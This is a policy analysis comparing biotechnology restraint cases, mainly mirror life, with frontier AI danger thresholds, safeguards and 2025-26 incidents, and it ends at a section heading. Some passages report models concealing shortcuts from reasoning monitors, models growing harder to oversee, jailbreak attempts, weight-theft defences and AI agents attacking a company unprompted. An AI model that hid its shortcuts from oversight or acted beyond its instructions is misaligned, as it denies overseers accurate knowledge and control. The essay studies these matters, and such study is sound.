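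*Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes points along the research path at which to stop and think, rather than permanent bans. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply in the same magazine, objects that this would help responsible researchers but do too little about people who want to cause a catastrophe. Alta Charo, a law professor who spoke at the workshop, argued that a pause with no stated conditions for ending it is really a prohibition, and that a badly worded prohibition stops work it was not meant to cover. Some bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s also stopped embryo research because their drafters had defined a fetus as beginning with a fertilised egg.

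The ability to build mirror life develops gradually, but the danger rises sharply once something can reproduce. Neither a mirror ribosome in a test tube nor a mirror genome would start an epidemic. Scientists could therefore complete every earlier step without an accident and learn almost nothing about how dangerous the last one was, so any limit on the research has to be based on argument rather than experience.

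### The critics

Ellington has also been a sceptic. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports his doubts that mirror bacteria would compete well in nature and his view that the alarm came too early. Others at the workshop agreed that significant evidence was missing. Researchers could fill some of the gap by testing mirror proteins on animals or lab-grown tissue, which would not require a mirror cell. But settling the matter would require making a mirror bacterium, which the signatories want to prevent. Biologists learned that recombinant DNA was a false alarm by relaxing the rules in stages, and nobody has proposed a safe way to do that with a mirror bacterium.

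Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University, called a ban "completely non-controversial" but saw no prospect of anyone making mirror life this decade. GMWatch reports that other scientists thought the warning distracted people from gain-of-function research, which could cause a pandemic now. They have a point that gain-of-function research is more urgent, but governments can restrict both kinds of research.

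Publicity might also give someone the idea of building a mirror organism. George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the signatories, has said that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. For now, the cost and difficulty protect against this better than silence would, and an attacker could not be sure of escaping harm. Silence was also risky because public funders had been paying well-meaning scientists to work towards the same organism.

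The most practical objection is that restraint will also limit useful chemistry. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory is trying to build a mirror ribosome, makes this case in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025). He accepts a ban on creating anything that could endanger health or the environment, but opposes a broad moratorium. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he sees mirror enzymes that break down plastic as one possible benefit. Adamala answers that pursuing mirror life is not worth the risk.

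Zhu's worry is reasonable. The signatories mostly did not seek to restrict his field, but drawing the line at the ribosome would stop his main project. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who had advised the US government on the ferret studies, told the workshop that people arguing about gain-of-function research during the pandemic had stopped distinguishing dangerous experiments from ordinary ones. He feared the same confusion between mirror molecules and mirror life, and the American suspension of tuberculosis projects in 2025 suggests such confusion can happen.

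Some participants also ask who funds the warnings. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) observes that public agencies funded the early science, while philanthropies concerned with human extinction have been associated with the recent warnings. Their involvement may explain why this danger received attention before others, but not why scientists with grants to build mirror cells gave up that goal.

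### Why restraint was cheap

Nobody sells mirror cells or depends on them for medical treatment, and no research group is known to be trying to make one. McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts the 2019 American grant to scientists who later joined the warning at $3 million. The researchers who stopped could continue working on ordinary synthetic cells or mirror drugs. If the danger turns out not to be real, the world will have lost a speculative way to make some molecules more cheaply.

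This advantage may not last. Glass can imagine a future drug company that promises to contain its mirror organisms and asks the public to trust it. Once profitable medicines depended on long mirror proteins, that company would have customers, investors and patients on its side, which is the entrenchment Collingridge described. Frontier AI already has all three, so stopping it at an early step would mean giving up far more.

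| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First expert warning | 1992 | A letter in *Science* |
| Salience | 2025 | The British government's expert roundtable |
| First serious harm | | |
| First binding rule | None general | Some American funders refuse support |

The funders' refusals arguably count as the first binding rule, but a company or government with its own half a billion dollars could ignore them.

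Officials took up the danger within weeks of the 2024 paper, but that was 33 years after the first warning, ten years longer than they took to respond to antibiotic resistance. The delay did no harm because mirror cells are so hard to make. If making them in 2019 had been as easy as editing an embryo, the scientists with grants might well have succeeded before anyone had studied the risk thoroughly.

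## What the biotechnology cases have in common

Officials took up embryo editing in the same year that scientists first called for restraint, but they took up mirror life only after 33 years. The table below covers the six cases in eight rows. It separates secret weapons from open pathogen research, and gene therapy from embryo editing, because their histories differed.

| Case | First expert warning | Salience | First serious harm | First binding rule | Years from warning to salience | Years from salience to rule |
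|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics in animal feed | 1945 | 1968 | Late 1940s | 1970 | 23 | 2 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | 1974 | None known | 1976 | 3 | 2 |
| Secret biological weapons | 1960s | 1969 | 1979 | 1975 | Up to 9 | 6 |
| Research that makes pathogens more dangerous | 2004 | 2011 | None proven | 2012 | 7 | 1 |
| DNA synthesis | 2002 | 2006 | None known | 2024 | 4 | 18 |
| Gene therapy | 1972 | 1982 | 1999 | 1985 | 10 | 3 |
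| Embryo editing | 2015 | 2015 | None confirmed | 2015 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Mirror life | 1992 | 2025 | None | None general | 33 | No rule yet |

Once a danger became salient, the first binding rule usually followed quickly, after a median of two years. Only DNA synthesis took longer than six. Dangers took longer to become salient, with a median of seven years after the first warning. That median excludes weapons because their first warning has no exact year.

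But the first rule often did little, and governments lost more time to weak first rules than to having no rule. In half of the rows, the response lag is at least 15 years: 18 for growth promoters in Sweden (the quickest country), at least 23 for Soviet weapons, 15 so far for pathogen research, and about 21 for DNA synthesis if the new American policy works as planned.

### Did salience come before harm?

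Going by the dates in the table, the danger became salient before any known serious harm in seven of the eight rows. In five of those seven, nobody has shown that serious harm happened, so the count makes the waiting strategy look better than it is. Only three rows have a date for harm. The danger became salient first for weapons and gene therapy, and harm came first for antibiotics.

Harm also seems to have made the risks of antibiotics salient. *Organic Acids and Potential for Modifying the Avian Gastrointestinal Tract* reports that an epidemic of resistant *Salmonella* between 1963 and 1965 led the British government to appoint the Swann committee.

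The count of seven depends on two disputed choices. If the Japanese army's wartime germ attacks count as the first harm from biological weapons, harm came before salience there too. Harm also came first in pathogen research if the 1977 influenza counts and came from a laboratory. Making both changes would reduce the count to five. Proof that COVID-19 came from an experiment to enhance a virus would not change the order, because officials had been debating such experiments since 2011, but it would mean that they still had no working restraint after eight years' notice.

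A working restraint clearly came before serious harm in only one case, recombinant DNA, which turned out to pose little danger. A looser standard would add three more. Gene therapy qualifies if it is enough that regulators kept trials small and could stop them quickly, although these safeguards did not prevent Jesse Gelsinger's death. Embryo editing qualifies in countries that enforced a ban, but China strengthened its criminal law only after He Jiankui's experiment. Mirror life qualifies if restraint can be voluntary and can apply to something nobody can yet do.

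### Which features went with timely restraint

Six features might explain why some restraints came in time. Several of the entries below are matters of judgement.

| Case | Sudden, visible harm | Attribution | Few actors | Cheap restraint | Existing regulator or funder | Response ready | Timely restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics in feed | No | Weak | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
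| Recombinant DNA | No harm | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret weapons | Yes, but hidden | After 13 years | Yes | No | No | Without inspections | No |
| Pathogen research | Disputed | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partly | No |
| DNA synthesis | No harm | Not needed | Fairly few | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Gene therapy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Embryo editing | No harm | Not needed | Yes | Yes | In some countries | Yes | In some countries |
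| Mirror life | No harm | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Funders only | Yes | So far |

Restraint did not require visible harm. Biologists restricted recombinant DNA research before anyone was hurt, and scientists who had hoped to build mirror cells gave up the idea without an accident. But visible harm did help gene therapy regulators act within months.

Low cost alone did not lead to prompt restraint. Giving up growth promoters cost Danish farmers very little, yet the United States still took decades to restrict them. Who bears the loss probably matters more. Farmers and drug companies knew exactly what they would lose, while future patients had no way of knowing that they would be the ones to benefit. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, were limiting only their own work.

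Banning growth promoters may also have become less costly while governments waited. According to *Antibiotic Use in European Pig Production*, early studies reported productivity gains of 1% to more than 10% from growth promoters, but the gain is smaller or negligible on modern, well-run farms. Farmers who objected in the 1970s may therefore have had more to lose than the Danish figures suggest. Livestock production did not fall substantially after the EU's total ban in 2006.

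Having an existing regulator was not enough either. The FDA had authority over animal feed throughout its long delay, and the US government could always have attached conditions to its grantees' DNA purchases.

Every case with some timely restraint had few actors, but so did secret weapons, which means few actors alone cannot explain the restraint. The combination that fits best is few actors, a body that can refuse them money or permission, and people who either want rules or lose little by them. This is only a hypothesis, because six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways and eight cases are too few to rule out many rival explanations.

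### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have a more general account of why governments act when they do. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 1984 book by John Kingdon, who described three largely independent streams: problems competing for attention, policies proposed as solutions, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. Change becomes possible when the streams meet in a "policy window". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) stresses that these windows are brief, and that the strongest proposals are already thought through and easy to carry out.

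Kingdon thought that statistics about a problem often fail to get it onto the agenda without a crisis, which he called a focusing event. Thomas Birkland later defined the term more strictly. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. In *After Disaster*, Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

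Gelsinger's death fits this definition well. The Sverdlovsk outbreak meets every condition except the last, because the Soviet government knew the cause and the public did not. Officials mostly learned of antibiotic resistance through slowly rising statistics.

Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which will change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings draw a lot of attention but often lead to no change in policy. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for policy change, and that experience has to accumulate. The federal laboratory accidents of 2014 fit this pattern, since three came to light within about two months.

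Lawmakers can also respond to the damage instead of its cause. Between March and August 2020, Congress passed 11 laws in response to COVID-19, including a $2 trillion relief package. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws dealt with the effects of the pandemic and did not try to prevent another. But they were writing during the pandemic, and the American restrictions on pathogen research came years later. So some opportunities for policy change last a long time or occur more than once.

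### Eight criteria for a warning event

Researchers who favour halting frontier AI development have proposed eight criteria that an event must meet to lead to effective action. They wrote the criteria with AI in mind, but the criteria can also be checked against past events in biotechnology.

| Criterion | Requirement | Biotechnology example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has to occur | Nobody is known to have attacked with synthetic DNA |
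| Timely | Prevention must still be possible afterwards | The escape of a mirror bacterium could come too late |
| Visceral | It has to make a strong impression | Most deaths from resistance look like ordinary deaths from infection |
| Sudden | People must not have time to get used to it | DNA became cheaper over two decades |
| Unexpected | It has to surprise those whose minds need changing | Virologists expected that someone could synthesise poliovirus |
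| Attribution | People have to blame the technology | Nobody knows where COVID-19 came from |
| Backlash | People must want less of the technology | When penicillin failed, doctors wanted newer antibiotics |
| Response availability | A worked-out policy needs to have advocates | No inspection system was ready after Sverdlovsk |

Attribution here refers to what people believe, which may be wrong. The 2014 accidents led to a pause in funding for gain-of-function research, even though none of them had involved it.

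The anthrax letters of 2001 were far more frightening and had a different effect. According to C.K., they were followed by nearly $1 billion for state and local health departments, tighter export controls on equipment such as fermenters, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. People feared terrorists and known agents such as anthrax. The synthesis of poliovirus a year after the letters prompted no new international rules, although the timing might have seemed good for getting DNA sales onto the agenda.

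The criteria have two weaknesses. Recombinant DNA and mirror life prompted restraint without a disaster, so they meet few of the criteria. The criteria also measure whether people will act, which people may do even when the danger is not real.

In January 1976, for example, a new influenza virus made 12 soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had caused the 1918 pandemic. The outbreak was sudden, alarming and early enough to act on, and health officials had a plan ready to vaccinate everyone in the country. No epidemic followed, but about 40 million Americans received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, six of them fatal.

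One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. His colleagues thought distribution would take too long. They had some reason to think so, because in the 1957 pandemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before large outbreaks began. They disagreed with him about whether the response lag was short enough to allow waiting.

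### How common are false alarms?

The best-known collection of slow responses is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), whose cases include asbestos, benzene and a petrol additive. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked each author to give the date of the first credible scientific warning, describe what regulators then did or failed to do, and set out the costs and benefits.

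Every case was a danger that authorities had missed or neglected. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but found none suitable. A second volume in 2013 tried to fill this gap. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, collecting 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

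They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was absent. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national agencies, and otherwise on scientific journals.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
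| Regulators had never acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| The real issue was a trade-off between two risks | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine false alarms were the swine flu vaccination, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food to kill bacteria, and extra maize planting in 1971 against a crop disease that did less damage than expected. Only the saccharin and food irradiation cases involved holding back a product. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution.

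Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He welcomed the attempt to count but thought the criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For instance, regulators often assume the worst plausible exposure as a precaution, and he said the study treated these assumptions as true values.

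The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. Scientists can seldom be confident that something is harmless, and when the chapter appeared the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Genetically modified organisms are among the 32 unsettled cases. If regulators acted in half of these cases and the risks prove absent, the number of false alarms will rise from four to 20. Alarms that never led to regulation can also do harm. Fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but the study does not count it as a false alarm because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

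The study also drew most of its 88 cases from a handful of works by critics of regulation, so it mainly tests how often those critics were right. It cannot show what share of all precautionary rules were mistaken. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, as applied to ordinary experiments, would probably meet the study's definition, but they are not on the list.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a less slanted list, compiled by an earlier researcher, of 31 public controversies over the dangers of technology between 1948 and 1971. He checked the warnings against later knowledge. Resources magazine's *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 were valid and 13, about two in five, were not. Mazur counted warnings whether or not anyone acted on them, so both results could be right. Many warnings are false, but regulators may ignore most of those.

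Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often true than warnings from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true. Most of the first warnings in biotechnology came from working scientists, which is some reason to take them seriously, although leading scientists also started the recombinant DNA scare.

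The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* argues that the two kinds of error are unequal. It says that if a warning prompts both precaution and research, and the research finds no danger, officials can cancel the precaution and society has lost only some time. If they do nothing about a real danger, the damage may be permanent. This is a good argument where the harm is irreversible and the restraint is not, but the lost time can be long. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983.

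### What the record leaves out

The six biotechnology cases are ones that people found interesting enough to study, usually because something went wrong or many experts feared it would, so they are not a representative sample. The best evidence for waiting would be a technology that drew serious warnings, went ahead without special rules and proved harmless. None of the six is like that, though Mazur's 13 false warnings suggest that such technologies may be common.

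Successful early restraint can also leave no record. If Pollack's telephone call had persuaded Berg to drop one experiment and nothing else had followed, historians would probably not know about it.

The eight rows are not independent tests either. The NIH committee on recombinant DNA later reviewed gene therapy trials, and two organisers of the Asilomar conference called for restraint on embryo editing 40 years later. The dangers of recombinant DNA proved mostly imaginary, but the response to them left people and institutions that were useful against real dangers. The swine flu mistake had a similar benefit, because it led to a national system for monitoring disease.

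Cases in which restraint came first and no harm followed are the hardest to learn from. Suppose officials think a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and they restrain the technology. Under restraint, the chance of ten years without harm is 90% if the danger is real and 100% if it is imaginary. After ten harmless years, the probability that the danger was real has fallen only from 50% to 47%.

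Suppose that without the restraint a real danger would have had only a 20% chance of staying quiet for ten years. The same quiet decade would then have lowered the probability that the danger was real to 17%. A restraint that works removes most of the evidence that could show whether it was necessary. Relaxing the rules in stages, as NIH did, can recover some of that evidence.

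## Setting danger thresholds for AI in advance

In most of the biotechnology cases, people decided what was too dangerous only once the danger was salient. AI developers have tried to decide earlier, by naming a level of ability and promising stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it.

Somebody has to choose the level at which AI counts as dangerous, because AI ability rises gradually. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored about 154, with a margin of error from about 152 to 158. No score on the index separates safe models from dangerous ones. Even if someone had set a threshold of 155, the margin of error would have left it unclear whether Gemini 3 Pro had crossed it.

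### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific measure if a specific sign of danger appears. In AI, it usually includes a capability threshold (the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards), a test of whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model counts as "High" in the first area if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then protect the model more strictly against misuse and theft.

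The test is usually the weakest part. Developers cannot ask novices to build a real weapon, so they rely on substitutes such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allowed for this in its policy by requiring stronger protections both for any model that reached a threshold and for any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below one. Under the waiting strategy, the same uncertainty is a reason to carry on.

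Developers also need a margin for growth between tests. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and the dangerous ability doubles every 129 days, which is METR's recent figure for the doubling time of task length. The ability could then grow about 2.7-fold between tests, so the company would have to set its threshold at about three-eighths of the level it fears to be sure of acting in time.

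### The safeguards of 2025

Anthropic first applied its stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had concluded that its previous model did not need them, but had warned that a model might soon. At the release, it still did not know whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold that required them. Anthropic later explained that, because test results had improved so much, it could no longer confidently rule out its best models helping people with a basic scientific education to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

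Some of the protections were meant to stop users from getting this help. Separate AI programs called classifiers checked what users asked and what the model answered, and blocked a narrow class of dangerous material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round such blocks. It was more worried about a long series of answers that would take someone through the whole process of making a weapon than about single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin, and it did not try to hide those facts.

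Other protections were meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief with the weights could run the model without the blocks. One of more than 100 security controls limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights, which helps because the files are large. If the weights took up two terabytes and an intruder could send out only ten gigabytes a day unnoticed, copying them would take 200 days.

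Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing these measures before any of its models needed them, so it could respond to the warning without delay. The measures also had fairly minor drawbacks and were easy to undo. They used a moderate amount of extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions, and Anthropic said it might relax them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

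OpenAI made a similar decision in July. ChatGPT Agent, a tool that can act on a user's behalf, was the first product it classified as High for biological risk, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the classification a precaution. It gave the same reason for classifying the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High.

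Both companies may have acted on a false alarm, since the trial that Chan and colleagues describe found no significant benefit to novices from models of that period. Their decisions still look right. The safeguards imposed little burden, models were improving quickly enough that later ones would probably need them, and proof of the danger might have come only after someone used a model in an attack.

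### How the promises have changed

A company can change commitments it wrote itself. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define safety Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. It had not published that definition when it released Opus 4, and it cited an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked.

Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, and METR reviewed their claims about AI doing AI research. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect in July. Its threshold for AI research depends on the speed of overall progress, whereas its weapons threshold depends on what a particular model can do.

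In 2025, OpenAI extended its High classification from one product to GPT-5. In November 2026, it proposed that leading developers adopt common limits.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Danger thresholds are hardest to set for AI's ability to do AI research. The fear is that models will help build their successors faster than people can check them, which would also leave less time to respond.

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 policy sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

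METR investigated how close Anthropic was. It spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

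| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from index scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Models could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

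These figures don't show whether Anthropic had passed its threshold, because the confidence interval includes 2. The second condition is also open to dispute. If AI caused four-fifths of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already passed the threshold.

Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate if faster progress is the danger, but the redactions force governments and the public to trust the judgement of a few evaluators. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities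 before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

Small differences in wording mattered. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A company with a threshold at 2 has a reason to care about the difference between 1.97 and 2, even though the lower figure is no safer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

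In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not rely on what it had observed from current models. A threshold that can be met by a forecast gives people more time, which they need when a danger is growing fast. But a company relying on its own forecast could also declare a threshold unmet, and few outsiders could tell whether it was right.

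The threshold may also come late, because AI could be doing much of the research before the overall pace doubles. Cotra argues that doubling the pace takes a much larger increase in research effort. Suppose better methods normally supply two-thirds of progress and growth in computing power supplies the rest. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double, because ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product, so labour alone would have to increase 2.5² times, or about sixfold. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she guesses about ten once she allows for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12, though people are poor judges of how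 much AI speeds them up.

People who watched only the public models had less chance of noticing the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models are consistent with one jump and otherwise steady progress, but the unreleased ones are not. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

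### A limit based on predicting text

Developers are also running out of tests that the best models find difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that does not depend on such tests. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare how well their models predict text.

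Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for doing well at tasks such as solving problems or writing code. Pachocki's measure covers only pretraining. A model's loss on a word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to that word before seeing it. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words.

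Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. This is an if-then commitment that uses a continuous scale instead of a pass mark. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many tests have become obsolete.

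Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss, one of which is that it reflects none of what models gain from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

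Kaplan's second objection is that developers could adjust their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Britain's restrictions on antibiotics also left another route open, because vets went on prescribing some of the drugs for whole herds after their use as growth promoters was banned.

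How much a limit would slow progress is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as among the best downloadable models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace. Ivanov is unsure it would, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that comparing companies is also difficult, because they split text into different units and test on different data.

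Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would fill the largest gap in Pachocki's proposal, but they would also bring back measurements that METR and Anthropic have struggled to agree on.

### When the signs of danger fade

Monitoring depends on models leaving readable signs of what they are doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for evidence of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer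 who counted only the open admissions would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that leading models are getting harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

Signs of danger that become harder to detect are a bigger problem for the waiting strategy than signs that appear slowly. Suppose dangerous behaviour doubles every year while the share that people can see halves. Observers will then count the same number of cases each year, so a threshold set at twice that number will never be reached. Antibiotic resistance killed people even though doctors could measure it in a laboratory and it did not become harder to detect as it spread.

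### Agreeing on the response beforehand

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) wants governments to decide in advance what warning signs to look for and how to respond. He gives an example from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed that the sign of an emergency would be sustained spread between people. Officials compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years and found no unusual rise. Agreeing on the sign beforehand kept the team from overreacting, and would also have made a real outbreak harder to dismiss.

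Panjabi believes that AI lacks this discipline. Bill Gates had warned that AI crossed a threshold for biological attacks this year, and Panjabi replies that nothing happened in response because nobody had decided what should happen. Each of his three triggers concerns the step from reading information on a screen to working in a laboratory, so a model that answers a dangerous question would not be enough to set off any of them.

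| Trigger | Action Panjabi pairs with it |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators try to misuse models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA company, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and ways to trace their output |
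| Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | DNA companies, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers screen more widely |

The principle is sound, but these pairs do not quite follow it, because the action in each pair is a way of detecting the trigger and so has to come before it. Without watermarks or tracing tools, a DNA company might not know that an AI system had designed the sequence it was asked to make. Evaluators have to test models before release to find the first trigger early. Panjabi does not say what officials should do once they detect a trigger.

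The bird flu trigger also had advantages that AI triggers lack. Health officials could compare new cases with years of hospital records, and they knew what sustained spread would look like. Nobody has a comparable record of how often novices fail at dangerous laboratory work, or of how many would now succeed with AI. Wider screening is the easiest of the three actions to justify without such a record. The American rules of November 2026 on DNA orders, which came a month after Panjabi's article, already require some of this screening from companies that supply federally funded scientists.

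## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 and what followed them

Frontier AI had four main warning events between September 2025 and September 2026. Hackers used it for espionage, a new model found serious flaws in every major operating system, a group of AI agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to, and researchers sought AI's help with dangerous viruses. Nobody is known to have died in any of them.

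### Espionage with little human labour

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using its Claude models to break into organisations. It reported the campaign on 13 November and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

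The damage was probably ordinary, since states routinely steal secrets, but the attacks took unusually little human labour. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few points in each attack. If human time limits such a group, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks. The models' output also contained errors, such as false reports of success, so the hackers still had to check it. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic published too little technical evidence for others to verify its account.

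### A model that finds software flaws

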